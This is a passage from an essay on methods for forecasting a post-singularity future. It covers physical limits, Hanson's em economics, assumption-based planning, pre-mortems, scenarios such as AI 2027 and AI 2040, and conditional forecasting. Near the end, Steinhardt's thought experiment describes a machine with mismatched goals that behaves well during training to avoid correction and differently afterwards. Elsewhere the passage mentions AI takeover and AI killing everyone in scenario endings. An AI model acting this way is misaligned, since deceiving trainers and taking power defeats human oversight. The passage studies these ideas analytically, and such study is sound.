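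Even people who saw a superhuman mind's plan might not understand how it would work. Yudkowsky imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might understand bringing in cold river water, but they wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the facts it relies on. A beaten chess player recognises checkmate, but people who lost control to a superhuman mind might not know which of its actions had defeated them. People who benefited from one might understand just as little.

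### Limits that apply to any mind

In 1998 Hanson gathered replies to Vinge from people mostly sympathetic to the idea of a singularity. Several thought the word "unknowable" had done harm by giving people a reason to stop thinking.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a useful prediction only has to make some futures more probable than others. Before the 1996 US election, for example, Bill Clinton was clearly the favourite to beat Bob Dole, though nobody could be sure he would. Nielsen then used physics to rule out some possibilities. As far as anyone knows, no signal can travel faster than light. In 1982 physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology without inventing the technology. Nielsen was much less sure that anyone could find such limits for political and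 economic institutions.

The limit on speed alone rules out a great deal. Suppose a civilisation spreads from Earth in every direction at the speed of light. After t years it fills a sphere with a radius of t light years, and the volume is proportional to t³. The volume therefore grows at a yearly rate of

3 / t

which is 3% after a hundred years and 0.3% after a thousand. If matter is spread fairly evenly, the supply of it can't keep growing faster than that, however clever the minds are. They could still get more value from each tonne, so this is a limit on materials and not directly on output.

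Some limits on prediction would apply even to a superintelligence. AI Impacts describes a pinball bouncing between disks, where each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about its position by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom has grown about 240-million-fold and is as large as a disk. Measuring five times more precisely would allow a superintelligence to predict only one more bounce. But even a child can predict that the ball will end up at the bottom of the table.

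Bostrom was bolder in his reply, predicting that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Astronomers have seen no such expansion, so either such minds are very rare or they don't all behave as he expected. He also suggested that a superintelligence would keep its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, so anyone who knew those values could predict the broad outcome. This forecast depends on engineers knowing how to give a machine the values they intend, and current methods are imperfect.

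Bostrom also argued that if the future were wholly unpredictable, nobody would have any reason to try to bring about a good singularity instead of a bad one. That would be very inconvenient, but it doesn't follow that the future is at least partly predictable.

Hanson objected to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly, whereas people can, and have developed sciences of mind that apply to many possible minds. He thought the future beyond a singularity would be hard to predict, as the future usually is, but not impossible. This is a fair reply to the goldfish comparison, but understanding an idea once someone explains it is much easier than thinking of it first. For example, a competent student can follow a proof that took mathematicians centuries to find.

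### Hanson's economics of copied minds

Hanson has since tried to show what ordinary social science can predict about a very strange future. *The Age of Em* (2016) supposes that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them as software. He calls these emulations "ems" and uses theories that most specialists already accept to predict their wages, cities, families and politics.

Hanson's argument about wages illustrates the method. Suppose that running an em costs $5,000 a year and its work earns $50,000. Anyone can profit by running another copy, so copies multiply until pay falls close to $5,000. Human wages can stay far above subsistence for generations because people take twenty years to raise, but an em can be made as quickly as a file can be copied. Hanson therefore predicts enormous total wealth alongside very low pay for each worker. Imagining today's office with faster staff would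 not lead to this prediction.

The argument needs competing owners, property that somebody protects, and no law against making copies, so critics can object that it still assumes the future will resemble the present in some ways. Hanson replies that basic economics has worked in very different societies. There is some support for this in a 1945 article by the economist R. A. Radford, which described how prisoners of war with almost no modern institutions used cigarettes as money, and how prices rose and fell with the supply of Red Cross parcels. But those prisoners were people, and so are ems in every respect that matters to the theory. In Vinge's terms, Hanson is describing weakly superhuman minds, so he has chosen a future that comes before the point where Vinge thinks prediction fails.

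In his 1998 contribution, Yudkowsky proposed a severe test for arguments about life after a singularity: a person should be able to program the argument into an AI that starts with no assumptions about the world. He asked whether there would even be conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one agent. The wage argument does fairly well on this test, because an AI could derive it from the cost of copying and the existence of rival buyers without knowing anything about human workplaces. But if one mind controlled everything, there would be no rival buyers and no market wage to predict. Hanson's forecasts of how ems would form friendships or choose leaders do worse, because they rely on human psychology.

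The philosopher Max More, who also replied to Vinge, expected a "Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so the economy would slow it down. His argument is plausible while a superintelligence depends on them, but would be much weaker once it had its own robots and factories. More allowed for an exception if advanced robotics came first.

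### Which claims survive

The less a claim about the future depends on what has changed, the more secure it is after a break with the present. The table lists claims roughly from most to least secure.

| Kind of claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical and mathematical limits | No signal outruns light | Present physics is right on the point |
| That a discovery will come | Someone finds a cheaper way to store energy | It is possible, and someone still wants it |
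| Effects of competition | Pay falls towards the cost of making another worker | Several rivals, and nobody able to stop the copying |
| Means that suit many goals | Powerful minds collect energy | The minds have lasting goals that need it |
| What the minds want | They keep their makers' values | The makers knew how to instil them |
| Human institutions | Courts honour shares that people bought today | Someone with enough power has a reason to enforce them |
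| Content of discoveries and exact plans | How the new way of storing energy works | The forecaster would have to invent it |

The prediction in the first row can be close to certain, but very little follows from it about how anyone will live. Most people want to know about the rows near the bottom, such as whether they will have a job or own their house. A forecaster can't base those predictions on the present merely because nothing else is available. For example, it is reasonable to predict that people will still own houses if somebody can explain who would protect their ownership, but otherwise the prediction is a guess.

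## Scenarios, assumption checks and conditional forecasts

A forecaster has to notice that her forecast depends on people still owning their houses before she can explain who would protect that ownership. Planners, forecasters and psychologists have developed several sensible methods for finding such assumptions, but there is little evidence that people who use them forecast any better.

### Assumption-based planning

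In the late 1980s the US Army was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead, mainly by extending current trends into a likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, explain that extending trends was reasonable while the Cold War kept the world fairly predictable, but not after the Soviet empire collapsed. Their alternative, developed at RAND, starts from an existing plan and has five steps:

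1. List the important assumptions, meaning claims about the future that would force big changes to the plan if they were false.
2. Look for plausible events that could break each assumption within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Find shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Find hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

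Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* illustrates the steps with a dinner date. The assumptions that deserve attention are both vulnerable and "load-bearing", meaning that the plan fails without them. On a first date, the other person's willingness to come is both. Repairing an unreliable car beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedge. The most dangerous assumptions are those nobody has written down, such as that the guest likes seafood. Dewar includes the belief that life "will go on pretty much as it has" among the things most people assume without noticing.

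The evidence for the method is a handful of anecdotes. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning seemed surprised, and the market turned before the company had finished thinking about a downturn. Dewar reports that a typical exercise finds one or two hidden assumptions of this kind. But Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. They judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test, because planners can find a method useful without planning any better.

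The second step also relies on the judgment that the method is supposed to correct. Dewar describes a group of US officers who met in 1940 to imagine how a war might start. One suggested a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismissed the idea out of hand. Similarly, someone who finds a future without courts absurd may list "courts protect property" as an assumption and then mark it as safe.

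### One sentence about 2050

The same steps work on a forecast. For example, "In 2050 AI does most jobs and people live on their savings" leaves much of the present unchanged, although it sounds radical.

| What the sentence assumes | What could break it by 2050 | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| People have savings | Those who grew up after the jobs went never had wages to save | Far fewer people in their twenties find paid work |
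| Ownership: companies still pay their shareholders | Whoever controls the machines keeps the profits | Dividends stop while profits soar |
| Law: courts and tax rules leave savers enough | Voters without savings outnumber savers and tax them heavily | Major parties promise to take over AI companies |
| Prices: savings buy what people need | Owners of machines outbid everyone else for land and electricity | Rent and power take a growing share of spending |
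| Money: a dollar saved today still buys something | A government that has lost its income tax prints money instead | Inflation stays high for several years |

The first assumption in the sentence, and the easiest to miss, is that people will still earn, save and then retire as they do today, even without most of today's jobs. If machines took over most jobs around 2035, someone aged 35 in 2050 would have been 20 at the time and would hardly have worked.

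The assumption about money depends on numbers missing from the sentence. At 2% inflation, $100 kept in cash from the end of 2026 would buy as much at the end of 2050 as about $62 buys now. At 10% inflation, it would buy only as much as about $10 buys now. Assumptions can also fail in the saver's favour. Someone who needs $30,000 a year must own $1 million if investments return 3% after inflation, but only $100,000 if they return 30%, as some might in an economy growing 30% a year.

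Trammell and Patel's argument probably depends most on its assumption about ownership, since nobody can live on shares that pay nothing. Their critics consider this assumption very vulnerable.

After this exercise, a forecaster might instead write that in 2050 AI does most jobs, older people live on shares because a government still enforces shareholders' rights, and younger people live on payments from a tax on the machines' owners. The new version makes more claims, so it is less likely to be entirely right. But readers can see what would have to stay the same, and can argue about it.

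*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which RAND published in April 2026, recommends agreeing in advance on which warning signs should trigger a rethink of policy, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. It also cautions against expecting these signs to prompt a policy response automatically. AI has passed professional examinations and mastered tests that its makers expected to stay hard for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

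### The pre-mortem

Mayland ended his forecast of driverless cars with a pre-mortem, a technique the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in a 2007 article for managers. The leader of a group asks members to imagine that their plan has failed, each member separately writes down why, and the group then revises the plan. Because the exercise assumes failure, members can raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

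In experiments that Mitchell, Russo and Pennington published in 1989, people who treated an event as certain gave longer explanations for it, with more specific incidents. Klein cited these experiments when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. The experiments do not fully support his claim, because longer explanations are not necessarily more accurate.

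People doing a pre-mortem can also assume that the future will resemble the present, because they tend to think of familiar causes. The failures Mayland imagined came from regulatory debates that were already under way, which is reasonable for a forecast to 2030. For a forecast to 2050, it would be better to do the exercise twice, first supposing that life has changed far more than predicted and then that it has hardly changed.

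### Scenario planning

Herman Kahn wrote scenarios at RAND in the 1950s to make people think through how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. His 1967 book with Wiener set out a "surprise-free" projection, which continued existing trends, alongside variations that departed from it. The term "surprise-free" at least made the assumption of continuity explicit.

The oil company Shell turned scenarios into a business method. In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues gave managers stories in which oil-producing countries restricted supply and prices jumped. Much of this happened in late 1973, and Shell gained a reputation for having adapted faster than its rivals. This is only one famous success, and nobody knows how Shell would have done without the stories.

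Wack's approach first separates what is already settled from what is uncertain. For example, everyone who will be 30 in 2050 is already alive. Planners then combine the main uncertainties into a few consistent stories and test their plan against each. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's Foresight project, gives policymakers five such scenarios to test their assumptions against.

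If done honestly, this sorting makes people defend what they hold constant. A common shortcut is to choose two uncertainties, such as whether AI progress is fast and whether countries cooperate, and write a story for each of the four combinations. All four stories may still have elections, wages and private companies, and readers are unlikely to question anything that appears in every one. Dewar's method is more systematic here because each story begins with the failure of an important assumption. He complains that consultants often write beautifully researched scenarios that have little to do with the client's plans.

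Another problem with detail is that adding an event to a story can make it seem more likely even though it must be less likely, as the analysts' judgments about Poland showed. Writing several stories doesn't solve this. For a 2005 book, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They found so many of the stories believable that the probabilities they gave added up to well over 100%. Forecasters can make the probabilities add up to 100%, but they may still give too much to the most vivid story.

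### What *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* hold fixed

Kokotajlo and colleagues built *AI 2027* from extrapolated trends, war games and expert comments. It has two endings. In one, a superintelligence kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, a small committee from an American company and the government controls the superintelligence. Because the story is so specific, they had to work out who does what and when, and readers can check it against events. Kokotajlo has revised the dates, but doing so corrects only part of such a story.

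In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a different objection, that the leading AI in the story gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argued that if AI can cure diseases within a few years, people should also have much better protection against engineered germs, and other countries and companies should have capable AIs of their own. The scenario therefore makes the all-else-equal assumption even though it seems to change everything. That assumption might be defensible if the leading AI advanced too fast for anyone to build defences, but the forecast then depends heavily on that speed.

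In July 2026 the group published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The group's announcement (AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*) presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040.

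AI Futures Project calls its method "scenario scrutiny". Someone who proposes a policy has to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail at this stage. The method's weakness is that the person who writes the story also chooses the obstacles.

The economy in *AI 2040* is very different from today's. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy roughly doubles every year and that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Politics changes much less. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would. Existing companies keep training AI, now in data centres that both countries inspect. In 2040 AIs take control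 of nuclear weapons, but human governments still decide everyday policy.

Some of this continuity is legitimate in a plan that aims to keep elected governments in charge, but a forecast that they would stay in charge needs to explain why they could. Critics have mostly focused on the politics. *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* identifies cooperation between two countries that deeply distrust each other as the biggest assumption the plan depends on. A commenter on the group's announcement points out that the US government never simply takes over the AI companies in the plan, although many voters might like it to. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objects that the plan "bakes in too much" and leaves too little room for trial and error. The group's reply, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, rejects this as a misrepresentation.

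Another critic, Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economics unconvincing and suggests that one absurd premise can justify dismissing a whole scenario. That rule is too harsh, because inspectors could count chips even if the growth figures are wrong. But the deal still partly depends on the economics, because the plan pays every American a "citizen's dividend" and the public might turn against the deal without it.

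The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, whereas an economy that doubles every year grows fourfold over the same period. The plan ties the dividend to computing power, which could grow faster than the economy, but most of the increase would still have to come from a larger share of output or from the price adjustment.

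The deal also depends on inspectors finding 98.5% of existing AI chips. The group estimates that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the time needed were inversely proportional to the number of hidden chips, hiding 4.5% would cut ten years to a little over three. Real AI development isn't that simple, but readers can identify the assumption and test it because the scenario gives numbers.

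### Robust decision-making

Someone who has to choose a policy may not need to know which future is most likely. In robust decision-making, analysts list possible policies and use a computer model to see how each would perform in hundreds or thousands of futures. They then look for the conditions in which a promising policy fails and try to improve the policy. RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes using this approach to find a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies.

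Analysts often measure regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best available policy in the same future. The invented scores below, out of 100, compare four ways of preparing for AI to replace workers.

| Policy | AI stalls | AI spreads slowly | AI does most jobs by 2035 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 100 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Retrain workers | 90 | 90 | 20 | 70 |
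| Pay everyone, starting now | 60 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Pay everyone if employment falls sharply | 85 | 80 | 75 | 15 |

Someone who gives the three futures chances of 50%, 40% and 10% would choose retraining, which has an average score of 83. The last policy averages 82 and isn't the best choice in any single future. But it never scores more than 15 points below the best choice, while retraining scores 70 points below it if AI does most jobs. That protection seems worth losing one point on average, especially if the 10% is little more than a guess.

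A policy can look robust simply because all the futures share the same hidden assumption. Every future in the table has a government that can tax, pay people and maintain the value of its currency. If the analyst added one in which the government had lost those powers, both payment policies might fail completely. Running a model thousands of times doesn't reveal this weakness if its equations keep the same institutions in place in every run.

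RAND's April 2026 review recommends investments that should be useful whenever powerful AI arrives, such as technical experts in government and the ability to test AI systems. It also gives the case against too much caution. If any risk of catastrophe justifies spending, almost any amount seems justified. The harm from too much caution is also easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions never pursued.

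### Conditional forecasts and early indicators

A conditional forecast is a forecast of one thing assuming that another has happened. It separates doubts about AI progress from doubts about its effects. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume rapid AI progress, the economists could no longer forecast low growth merely because they thought rapid progress unlikely. But they could still assume that the mix of occupations would stay as it is today, because assuming one change doesn't make anyone reconsider the rest.

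Conditional forecasts can also show which early events to watch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a singularity by 2050. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and that she would raise her estimate to 30% if it did. Her estimate if it doesn't happen must then be 5%, because the two possibilities have to average out to her present view:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

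If she says she would stay at 10% without the event, she has contradicted herself. Her expected change of mind is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5, or 8 percentage points. A more dramatic event that would raise her estimate to 90% but has only a 1% chance of happening gives an expected change of about 1.6 points, so the less dramatic event is the better one to watch.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea to find better questions about the risk that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters. Each person estimated the risk and then named events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters judged how likely each event was and how much they would change their minds if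 it happened or didn't.

Among the questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites (p = 0.025). The later questions were eleven times as informative on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. One of the best indicators for 2030 covers several ways in which AI systems could take power away from people, such as freezing assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

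The study is small, and the interviews and question-writing took a lot of work. Even the best question scored only 6.3% of the maximum possible information, so most of the uncertainty would remain after its answer was known. More importantly, the scores measure how much the superforecasters expected to change their minds, not whether they would be right to do so. The first indicators resolve in 2030, when the researchers can check whether the forecasters update as they said they would. It will take much longer to learn whether the updates made the forecasts more accurate.

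### Steinhardt's thought experiments

Early indicators are useful only if someone has thought of the right ones. Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the earlier experiment on AI test scores, argued in a 2022 series of essays that forecasters rely too much on existing AI systems. Current systems are a reasonable starting point, but a large enough quantitative change can produce new behaviour. For example, a small piece of uranium cannot sustain a nuclear chain reaction, but a large, dense mass of it can.

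Steinhardt therefore also draws ideas from human beings, who can do some things that current machines can't, and from thought experiments about a machine that is extremely good at achieving its goals. For instance, suppose the machine's goals differ from those its trainers intended, and it understands that the trainers will change it if they find out. It then has a reason to behave well during training and differently afterwards. Someone who has studied only machines too simple to understand their own training would have little reason to predict this.

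The thought experiment shows that such behaviour could make sense, but not how likely it is or when it might appear. It also assumes that the machine has stable goals and can plan well, and either assumption may be false. Researchers can make the idea more useful by working out what a weaker version of the behaviour would look like and searching for it in existing systems. Finding it would be evidence for the idea, while failing to find it would make the behaviour less likely in machines of that kind, though a more capable machine might still behave that way.

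### What the April 2026 review could not settle

RAND's review covers expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and trend extrapolation. It counts the use of observable data as a strength of extrapolation, but warns that a method that assumes continuity can't predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The review has the same limitation, since most of its analysis assumes that investment and progress in AI will continue. It acknowledges this and mentions that technical limits, tighter credit or a public backlash could end the trend, but does not develop a scenario in which that happens.

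Language models wrote most of the review's text, and the human researchers checked and revised it. They found no errors that consistently favoured one side, but still watched for blind spots the models might share.

One gap it describes is the lack of independent testing. Single teams or individuals built most of the influential models of AI progress, and other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results or find errors in the code. Another gap is that forecasts of artificial general intelligence have no track record.

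Forecasts can also affect the trends they describe. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, but companies then used it to set their research targets, which helped sustain the trend. An extrapolation may therefore succeed partly because people believe it, and fail once they stop. Forecasters who treat a trend as a fact of nature will miss this. Dewar's first step would be a good place to list who has to keep believing in the trend.

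Researchers could test some of these methods now by asking several hundred forecasters the same questions about what will happen with AI and the economy in the next two years. They could randomly assign some forecasters to list their assumptions first, others to do a pre-mortem, and the rest to forecast as usual. If the first two groups were no more accurate than the third, there would be less reason to trust the methods for forecasts about 2050. Better accuracy would be encouraging, although two years may be too short for the most important assumptions to fail.
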